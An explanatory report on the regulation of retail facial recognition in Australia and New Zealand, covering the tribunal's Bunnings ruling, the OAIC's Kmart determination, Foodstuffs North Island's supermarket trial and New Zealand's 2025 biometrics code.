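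The tribunal relied on security experts who thought that no alternative available to Bunnings would consistently identify repeat offenders. The stores are large and have several entrances, and customers can drive into them. Their shelves hold axes, screwdrivers and drills that an offender could use as weapons. The tribunal considered this environment "significantly different from that of most other retailers".

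Proportionality depended mainly on Bunnings' records, which showed organised theft and serious abuse by repeat offenders, with staff in a store facing threats or abuse at least every two to three days. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* also attributes the result to this evidence. The tribunal weighed it against the intrusion on privacy, which the system's design had reduced. The system deleted non-matching data within milliseconds, hackers were unlikely to get at that data, and nobody could rebuild a face from a template. The fast deletion helped Bunnings comply with the Act, although it did not put the company outside the Act's scope.

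Bunnings was therefore entitled to scan faces without consent, but only to fight serious retail crime and protect people in its stores. iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reported that the tribunal had reversed most of the OAIC's ruling, while the OAIC called the decision "an important reiteration" of privacy principles. The OAIC is closer to the truth if we count breaches, because three of the four still stand. But those three concern signs and paperwork, which a company can fix fairly cheaply, while the fourth determined whether Bunnings could use the system at all.

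### Whether the ruling opens the door

Kind did not appeal. In a statement published by the OAIC, Kind told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light", and stressed that the bar remained high and that each retailer would need a detailed risk assessment for its own circumstances. Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision* dates the statement to 5 March 2026.

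Critics have since had reason to doubt that retailers will read it so narrowly. In September 2026, Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* reported that trials by the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths had prompted warnings about mistaken identity and the gradual spread of mass surveillance. Bunnings will bring the technology back from early 2027, beginning in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reported that privacy experts quickly called this a dangerous precedent. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* adds that the government committed in 2023 to new protections for facial recognition and a general test of fair and reasonable use, but that these reforms were still not in place.

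The critics have a good point about alternatives. The tribunal found that no other measure could identify repeat offenders "in the way that FRT did". That is true of almost any shop, since no guard can remember hundreds of faces, so if an alternative has to do what facial recognition does, there will hardly ever be one. The rest of the evidence, about violence, vehicles and power tools, limits the ruling. A supermarket may well have repeat offenders, but it would have to show why its stores present a comparable problem. Kind's reading is therefore reasonable, though it depends on later tribunals giving those facts as much weight as this one did.

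The Australian Retail Council, the retailers' lobby group, says that 10% of offenders commit about 60% of retail crime and that repeat offenders are up to four times more likely to be violent (Kelly, 2026, *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*). If this is right, watching for a short list of faces could prevent a good deal of harm, which favours the tribunal's view of suitability over Kind's.

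The council also commissioned a poll in which 81% of people supported using the technology to identify someone who had previously threatened shop staff with a weapon. But in the OAIC's own survey, the share of Australians who named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. The two results are compatible, because people may want a shop to recognise an armed robber and still dislike being scanned themselves. The council asked about the use that is easiest to justify, so its result doesn't measure how many people would accept scans of everyone to catch shoplifters.

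### What a retailer now has to show

The OAIC updated its guidance on 29 July 2026 to take account of the ruling. Under the guidance, a retailer needs a legal basis before it starts using facial recognition, and consent will seldom provide one in a shop that anyone can enter. Customers do not consent merely by walking past a sign at the door. Consent might work where customers book ahead or sign up as members. This is a change of emphasis. In 2024 Kind had told retailers that they would need informed consent even if the technology was necessary and proportionate, whereas the OAIC now explains more fully when an exception can replace consent.

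Another law can also supply the basis, but only if it expressly provides for facial recognition or for something that directly entails it. South Australia, for instance, requires facial recognition in venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines, to keep out barred gamblers. A law that only required venues to keep those gamblers out would not be enough.

Most shops will have to rely on one of the two permitted general situations, which means gathering evidence on each of the three questions. The OAIC expects a retailer to identify the threat, explain why it is serious, and decide how to measure whether the system helps. It also expects the retailer to consider guards, better cameras, staff training, court orders against known offenders and closer work with the police. The OAIC counts a measure as an alternative if it could practically and effectively help to achieve the same outcome,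 even if it is less effective than facial recognition. This test is stricter than the one some retailers will take from the tribunal's words.

Scanning everyone to deal with less serious conduct that is neither violent nor repeated would not be proportionate. Even for serious crime, a system that is only partly effective may not justify the intrusion.

A chain can assess several stores together only if they are substantially similar, and it should record why it thinks so. This may be one of the more important parts of the guidance for a national rollout, because frequent violence at a large city store is weak evidence of the risk at a quiet country store.

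The retailer also has several duties that apply whatever its legal basis:

- It should do a privacy impact assessment first, and the OAIC strongly recommends publishing it.
- Its notices must say that facial recognition is in use and what it is for. A general warning about cameras is not enough, and the duty covers everyone whose face the system captures.
- It must take reasonable steps to keep the system accurate and deal with bias, for example by testing it and having a person verify matches.
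- It should generally delete the data of people who do not match immediately, and decide how long it needs the rest.
- It remains responsible if an outside company runs the system.

From 10 December 2026, the duty to disclose automated decisions may also apply, for example if a facial recognition match keeps someone out of a shop that sells essential goods.

### Kmart and the returns counter

Kmart used facial recognition mainly to catch people who asked for refunds on things they had not bought. It began with one store on 22 June 2020, added 27 more between July and December 2021, and stopped on 15 July 2022. *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025) describes a system that took five or six images of every person at the entrance, did the same for anyone who went to the returns counter, and made a template from the best image each time.

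The software compared the face at the counter with two databases, one of everybody who had entered that store and one of suspected refund fraudsters from all 28 stores. If a customer had no receipt or something else looked suspicious, staff could call up footage of the customer coming in. The published determination redacts what staff were looking for, but presumably they were checking whether the customer had been carrying the item.

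This design meant that Kmart could not delete people's data in milliseconds, because it had to keep every shopper's template long enough to recognise them at the counter. The length of that period is also redacted in the determination. A Kmart spokesperson told SBS's *Unlawful* that the company retained images only if they matched a suspect, but this leaves out the period when the database held every shopper's data.

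On 26 August 2025 Kind found that Kmart had breached the Act. Kmart relied only on the exception for unlawful activity. Kind accepted that it had reason to suspect refund fraud, and that the manager who sponsored the trial sincerely thought the system necessary, but did not think the belief was reasonable. The same three questions led to a very different answer from the one the tribunal later gave for Bunnings:

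| Question | Bunnings, as the ART saw it | Kmart, as Kind saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Identified few offenders, but let staff remove them before violence began | Worked against some kinds of refund fraud, and prevented little of it |
| Alternatives | None that could consistently identify repeat offenders | Receipts, security tags, more loss-prevention staff, or a returns counter at the entrance |
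| Proportionality | Frequent threats and abuse, against a very brief scan | Small savings for a company with A$9.2 billion in revenue, against scans of every shopper |

Kmart and Kind disagreed most about the alternatives. Kmart said that an alternative should count only if it was as effective as facial recognition. Kind replied that shops normally combine several imperfect measures, so it makes little sense to compare each one separately with facial recognition. Kind also rejected Kmart's definition of the action it needed to take as checking customers against its databases, because only the databases could meet that definition. The tribunal came close to the same circular argument when it commented that nothing else identified offenders in the way facial recognition did.

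Kmart had little evidence that it had considered the alternatives at the time. Kmart, like Bunnings, belongs to the Wesfarmers group, whose internal standards required a comparison with other reasonable options. According to Kmart's compliance checklists, an earlier loss-prevention team had not handed over any such comparison. Kind saw no privacy impact assessment either.

Since August 2024 Kmart has required proof of purchase when customers return an item because they changed their minds. This suggests that it always had a less intrusive option, but the company says that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025. This increase is probably its best argument, because violence is what persuaded the tribunal in the Bunnings case. Kind answered that a customer may become aggressive whenever staff refuse a refund, however they detected the fraud.

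The findings on notice look harder for Kmart to overturn. Its system ran for about 15 months in the first store before the company updated its signs. The new signs said, "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology," but did not explain why Kmart was using it. A staff guide said employees should "under no circumstances" tell customers about the technology. Kmart argued that it owed no notice to people who did not match because it had not collected their personal information. But the tribunal has since ruled in the Bunnings case that even a momentary scan is a collection.

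Kind ordered Kmart to apologise on its website and in the 28 stores, publish an account of what it had done, and destroy the data after keeping it for 12 months. On the day the OAIC published the determination, Kind denied in a post titled *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society?* that two rulings against two retailers amounted to an effective ban. Her denial became more credible once the tribunal showed that a retailer could meet the test.

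Kmart's case is now before the ART, which has scheduled hearings for early 2027. The Bunnings decision helps Kmart on suitability, since a system can be suitable even if it doesn't catch most offenders. Kmart's case is weaker than Bunnings's on the other two questions, because its main problem was financial loss, it kept shoppers' data for longer, and it could have moved the returns counter. If the tribunal sides with Kmart, the OAIC will find it hard to argue that only serious or violent crime justifies scanning everyone, because refund fraud is common in retail.

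## New Zealand's supermarket trial and biometrics code, 2022 to 2026

New Zealand's dispute over facial recognition in shops also became public in November 2022, when Consumer NZ revealed that Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, was using the technology in 29 stores. According to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, the company had been using it since at least 2018. The OPC asked whether Foodstuffs had recorded any effect on people's safety, and apparently it had not. Liz MacPherson, the deputy commissioner, said the office would not want a nationwide rollout without a trial.

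Foodstuffs ran the supermarket trial in 2024, and Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster held an inquiry alongside it. Meanwhile, his office was writing a binding code for biometrics. The code requires an organisation to show that a system works before it starts scanning people, or to run a trial to find out.

### From consultation to code

The OPC consulted on biometrics in 2022, then published a first draft of the code in April 2024 and a revised draft that December. Webster issued the final version on 21 July 2025.

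The Privacy Act already covered facial recognition, as Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified* points out, but it applied the same principles to a face template as to a mailing list. A code could add new duties, which guidance could not. RNZ's *Stronger rules planned for use of biometric data* (2025) reported Webster's view that the use of biometrics was increasing. The Foodstuffs case also supports binding rules, because the company had used the technology for about four years without finding out whether it made anyone safer, and no principle expressly required it to measure this.

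In the second draft, the OPC gave organisations that already used biometrics more time to comply. It also added the option of a trial, which suits a company in Foodstuffs' position.

### The trial in 25 supermarkets

The trial ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024 in 25 New World and PAK'nSAVE stores. The system compared every visitor's face with a watchlist of people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence. Each store had its own list and could not share it. If the software found a likely match, it sent an alert to a handheld device, and two trained staff were supposed to check the match before anyone acted on it.

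The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, including many scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999% of them within a minute. The system produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, and 1,208 of these were confirmed matches.

Foodstuffs paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the results. Julian Benefield, the company's lawyer, told RNZ (2024) that the evaluators compared changes in harmful behaviour in the trial stores with changes in other stores. They also looked for cases in which staff turned away an offender the system had detected. In SupermarketNews' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends*, Foodstuffs claimed that trial stores had become about 40% better than the comparison stores at recognising people it had banned.

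Scarlatti's best estimate was that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* equates this reduction to about 100 events, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. Scarlatti attributed around half the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence.

### How much the estimate can show

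Stores were not assigned at random, so trial stores may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. The comparison also weakened as the trial went on. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical guest post for a civil liberties group, cites passages of the inquiry report stating that stores without the technology stopped reporting regularly and that the evaluators changed their method. If comparison stores stop recording incidents, they look safer than they are, which makes facial recognition look less effective. But offenders who avoid trial stores may go to other supermarkets instead, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

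The number of events is also hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. Foodstuffs first announced that the trial had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse. Consumer NZ objected that this was as many as the company had reported in all 320 of its stores over six months. The final estimate is lower, but if 100 fewer events was a 16% reduction, about 600 would otherwise have happened in just 25 stores. Presumably the evaluators counted more kinds of behaviour, or the trial stores recorded incidents more carefully. Either way, the 100 events are not comparable with the company's published crime statistics.

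The OPC gave particular weight to violence. interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* quotes the inquiry report's finding that 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial involved physical violence, compared with one of 48 in the second half. The fall is large, but it is based on 13 violent incidents and has no comparison group.

More seriously, the trial only compared stores with and without facial recognition. It didn't compare facial recognition with extra guards, which most customers in a Foodstuffs survey preferred in principle, according to Sagen. The results are decent evidence that the technology helped in these stores, but something less intrusive might have worked as well.

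### Mistaken identity and bias

Staff approached the wrong person at least nine times and asked two of those people to leave. Foodstuffs blamed all nine cases on human error and said it had been right more than 98% of the time. Nine mistakes are about 0.5% of all alerts, but about 1% of approaches, because staff approached people after only around half of the alerts.

The true figure may be higher because the stores kept poor records. Sagen counts 117 potential failures to verify a match, but that total overstates what the inquiry found. In 104 of those cases, staff notes did not make clear whether the match was right or whether anyone approached the person. Some of the 104 may have been mistakes, but nobody can now say how many.

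In the best-known case, a supermarket in Rotorua banned a Māori woman even though she had shown identification to staff to prove that they had the wrong person. Webster had warned at the start of the trial that the software was not trained on New Zealand's population and might misidentify Māori, Pacific, Indian and Asian shoppers. The trial could not show whether it did, because Foodstuffs collected no ethnicity data, citing privacy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data and AI ethicist, told Consumer NZ that staff could at least have noted when a person was obviously not white. His criticism seems reasonable, since the trial was meant to examine the risks.

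The handheld devices made mistakes more likely because they showed extreme close-ups of faces without hair or clothing, so staff had trouble finding the right person in a busy store. During the trial Foodstuffs raised the match score needed for an alert from 90% to 92.5%, and interest.co.nz reports that Webster suggested 94% might be appropriate in regular use. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts, but the system also misses more people on the watchlist.

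### What Webster concluded

Webster announced on 4 June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the system captured every visitor's face, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, these safeguards included fast deletion and human checks. Foodstuffs also kept children and people it thought vulnerable off the watchlists and did not let anyone use the images to train software.

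But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) urged "a degree of caution" about the results because of the possible bias. Before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or expanded it, Webster wanted the company to make its documents and settings match what staff actually did. He also expected it to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and the way stores responded.

Sagen questions whether the OPC could judge the trial impartially after proposing it and working closely with Foodstuffs. Webster said openly that his office had given feedback on the safeguards. That involvement probably made the trial safer for shoppers, but it also meant the OPC was partly assessing its own advice.

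Warner reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers, much as Kind later said of the Bunnings ruling. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, nevertheless relied on it for a trial that began in three Christchurch stores in late October 2025. The company's proportionality assessment cited the North Island result as evidence that the technology was effective, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

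### What the code covers

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) applies when a technological system compares or analyses biometric information to do one of three things:

- identify someone, for example by comparing a face with a watchlist
- verify that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone checks its owner's face
- categorise people, for example by estimating their age or mood

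The code covers information from a person's face, fingerprint or voice, or from behaviour such as their walk or typing rhythm. Adding a human check does not exempt a system, but the code does not cover processes that rely mainly on human analysis. It also excludes DNA and other biological material, brain activity, and health information that health agencies handle.

The biometrics code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses of biometrics. Organisations already using them had until 3 August 2026 to comply. The later date would apply to the South Island supermarkets, since their trial had begun a few days before the code took effect.

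### The test before anyone is scanned

Rule 1 is the most demanding part of the code. Before an agency (the Act's word for any organisation, public or private) collects biometric information, it needs a lawful purpose connected with its work. The processing must be effective for that purpose, and no alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably be as effective. The agency must also adopt reasonable safeguards and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people.

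New Zealand's wording on alternatives is more favourable to retailers than the Australian guidance, under which a less effective measure still counts as an alternative. In New Zealand, a shop can reject extra security guards if they would not work as well as facial recognition.

The proportionality requirement limits this advantage. The agency has to weigh the benefits against the privacy risks, which include misidentification, bias and surveillance in places where people don't expect it. It must also consider the cultural effects on Māori. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the risk, while a private benefit to the agency has to outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A supermarket that wants to prevent assaults can argue that the public benefits, but one that mainly wants to reduce stock losses will find the test harder to meet.

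An agency that cannot yet show that its system is effective and necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. It can postpone only that part of the test. From the first day, it must have the safeguards in place and believe that the system is proportionate.

### A watchlist under the remaining rules

Suppose a supermarket has passed this test and wants to recognise people it has banned for violence. The other rules then apply roughly as follows:

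- Rule 2: The shop generally has to collect face images from the people themselves, as a camera at the entrance does. It can get a photograph elsewhere if an exception applies, such as a serious threat to someone's life or health.
- Rule 3: A clear and conspicuous notice must tell shoppers, before or as the camera scans them, that the shop is collecting biometric information, exactly why, and whether they have an alternative. It must also tell them where to find out more. Details such as how long the shop keeps the data, how to complain and whether people can see its proportionality assessment may follow soon afterwards if earlier notice isn't practicable.
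- Rule 3A: If another store supplies a banned person's photograph, the shop has to take reasonable steps to tell that person as soon as it reasonably can.
- Rule 4: The collection has to be lawful, fair and not unreasonably intrusive, particularly for children.
- Rule 5: The shop has to keep the data secure, including when a supplier runs the system.
- Rules 6 and 7: People can ask whether the shop holds their biometric information, see it and request a correction. If the shop refuses to correct it, they can have their own statement attached.
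- Rule 8: The shop must take reasonable steps to check accuracy before using the data. This probably means using clear watchlist photographs and having staff check each alert.
- Rule 9: It cannot keep data longer than it needs to, which for a shopper who matches nobody is hardly any time at all.
- Rule 10: It generally cannot use the data for another purpose or another type of biometric processing.
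- Rules 11 and 12: It can give the watchlist to another shop only on limited grounds, and a recipient overseas generally has to provide comparable protection.
- Rule 13: It can use a template as a person's unique identifier only if this is necessary for it to work efficiently.

Parliament added a general duty to tell people when an agency collects their information from someone else, and in March 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner added a matching rule, 3A, to the code that Webster had issued in 2025. The rule took effect on 1 May 2026, though existing systems had until August to comply.

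Both notice rules make an exception where telling people would prejudice the purpose of the collection. A retailer might argue that a sign warns offenders to cover their faces. That argument would be weak for a system like the one Foodstuffs tested, since Scarlatti attributed about half of its benefit to deterrence.

### Limits on inferring moods and traits

Rule 10 also restricts biometric categorisation, even where a system would pass the test in rule 1. A shop generally may not analyse customers' faces to infer their emotions, personality or intentions, or to sort them by sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation, but it may estimate their age. In Australia, 7-Eleven's survey software estimated both age and gender. The New Zealand code would normally allow only the age estimates.

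There are several exceptions. An employer can use a system that detects whether a driver is tired if the employer reasonably believes this is necessary to reduce a safety risk. An agency can infer health information if the person has expressly authorised it. Broader exceptions cover help for disabled people, serious threats to safety, and research with ethical approval.

The definition of categorisation excludes a "readily apparent expression", meaning one that a person could see or hear without biometric technology. Software that only detects a smile is therefore not categorising anyone, but software that infers from the smile that a customer is happy probably is. Companies may well dispute the boundary between detecting an expression and inferring something from it.

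### Objections, and enforcement so far

Sagen wanted explicit consent, as Kind had required in Australia at the time. The Australian tribunal has since let Bunnings scan shoppers without it, so the two countries' positions are closer than they were. Consent would also mean little in a town with one supermarket, as Sagen acknowledges. The code relies instead on the agency's evidence and safeguards. This protects people only if someone checks the evidence, but the code doesn't require an agency to publish its proportionality assessment or get the OPC's approval before it starts.

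Retailers were more concerned about being able to use the technology. In comments published by Scoop, Carolyn Young of the lobby group Retail NZ welcomed the Foodstuffs result as an example for the whole sector. The group says retail crime costs more than NZ$2.6 billion a year. The OPC does not expect every business to run a trial as Foodstuffs did. Webster says privacy and progress are not an "either/or" choice, and that businesses can introduce biometrics while giving people confidence that they are doing it safely and fairly.

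By early December 2026 there appeared to have been no public enforcement action under the code, which had applied to existing systems for only four months. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner has published general guidance on using biometrics legally. But according to its *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026), in late September it was still writing detailed guidance on facial recognition for retailers and had no release date for it.

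A case outside biometrics gives some idea of how the office deals with an uncooperative company. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *PBN/3886 [2026] NZPrivCmr3* (2026) concerns an organisation with an overseas parent whose privacy policies did not mention New Zealand law. The organisation stopped answering the OPC's questions. Webster responded with an adverse comment, a formal criticism that he usually makes public. He sent this one only to the parent company and the organisation's accrediting body. This may have been a sensible way to get results, but other companies learn little from criticism of an unnamed organisation.

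### Smart glasses and the call for a stronger Act

On 28 August 2026 Webster set out his expectations for smart glasses, which can record people without their noticing. He said he would be more worried if manufacturers added facial recognition. The Privacy Act generally lets people collect information for personal or domestic purposes, so someone who films a stranger for those purposes will probably not break the law. This exception does not apply if the filming or sharing would be "highly offensive". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026) explains that this depends on how the filming was done, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the person being filmed is. Disabling the warning light could make the filming more offensive.

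The exception for personal use does not apply to an employer that gives staff smart glasses. The employer needs a lawful purpose, has to be open about the recording and should have a policy on the glasses' use. Webster agreed that the law on these devices needed review. His biometrics code cannot cover personal use, since he made it under the same Act that contains the exception.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner published *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026) on 25 November, after a run of data breaches and cyber attacks. In it, Webster said that AI was "really upping the stakes". He said that organisations often thought about privacy only after they had bought the technology or collected the data, and that compliance with the Act "remains too low".

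The statement cited a 2026 survey in which 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious privacy breaches, 70% supported a power to audit organisations, and 67% supported small infringement penalties. The survey report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Research on Privacy Concerns and Use of Personal Information* (2026), gives slightly higher figures of 75%, 74% and 72%, each down two or three points from 2025.

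The same survey, of 1,245 adults in March 2026, found that 47% were concerned about facial recognition in shops, up from 41% a year earlier. Among Māori, 55% were concerned. Yet 62% of all respondents supported more use of surveillance technology to reduce theft from businesses, so many people seem to want both the technology and stricter control of it.

Webster has been asking for a stronger Privacy Act since before the code took full effect. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *New Zealand Needs Privacy Act Modernisation* proposes a right to have personal information erased, much larger penalties, a requirement that organisations show they comply, and stronger protection against automated decisions. The larger penalties would make the most difference to the biometrics code, because the current maximum fine would have little effect on a supermarket chain. The Office's *Privacy Act 2020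 turns 5 changes are needed* contrasts Australia's multimillion-dollar penalties with New Zealand's lack of a civil penalty regime.
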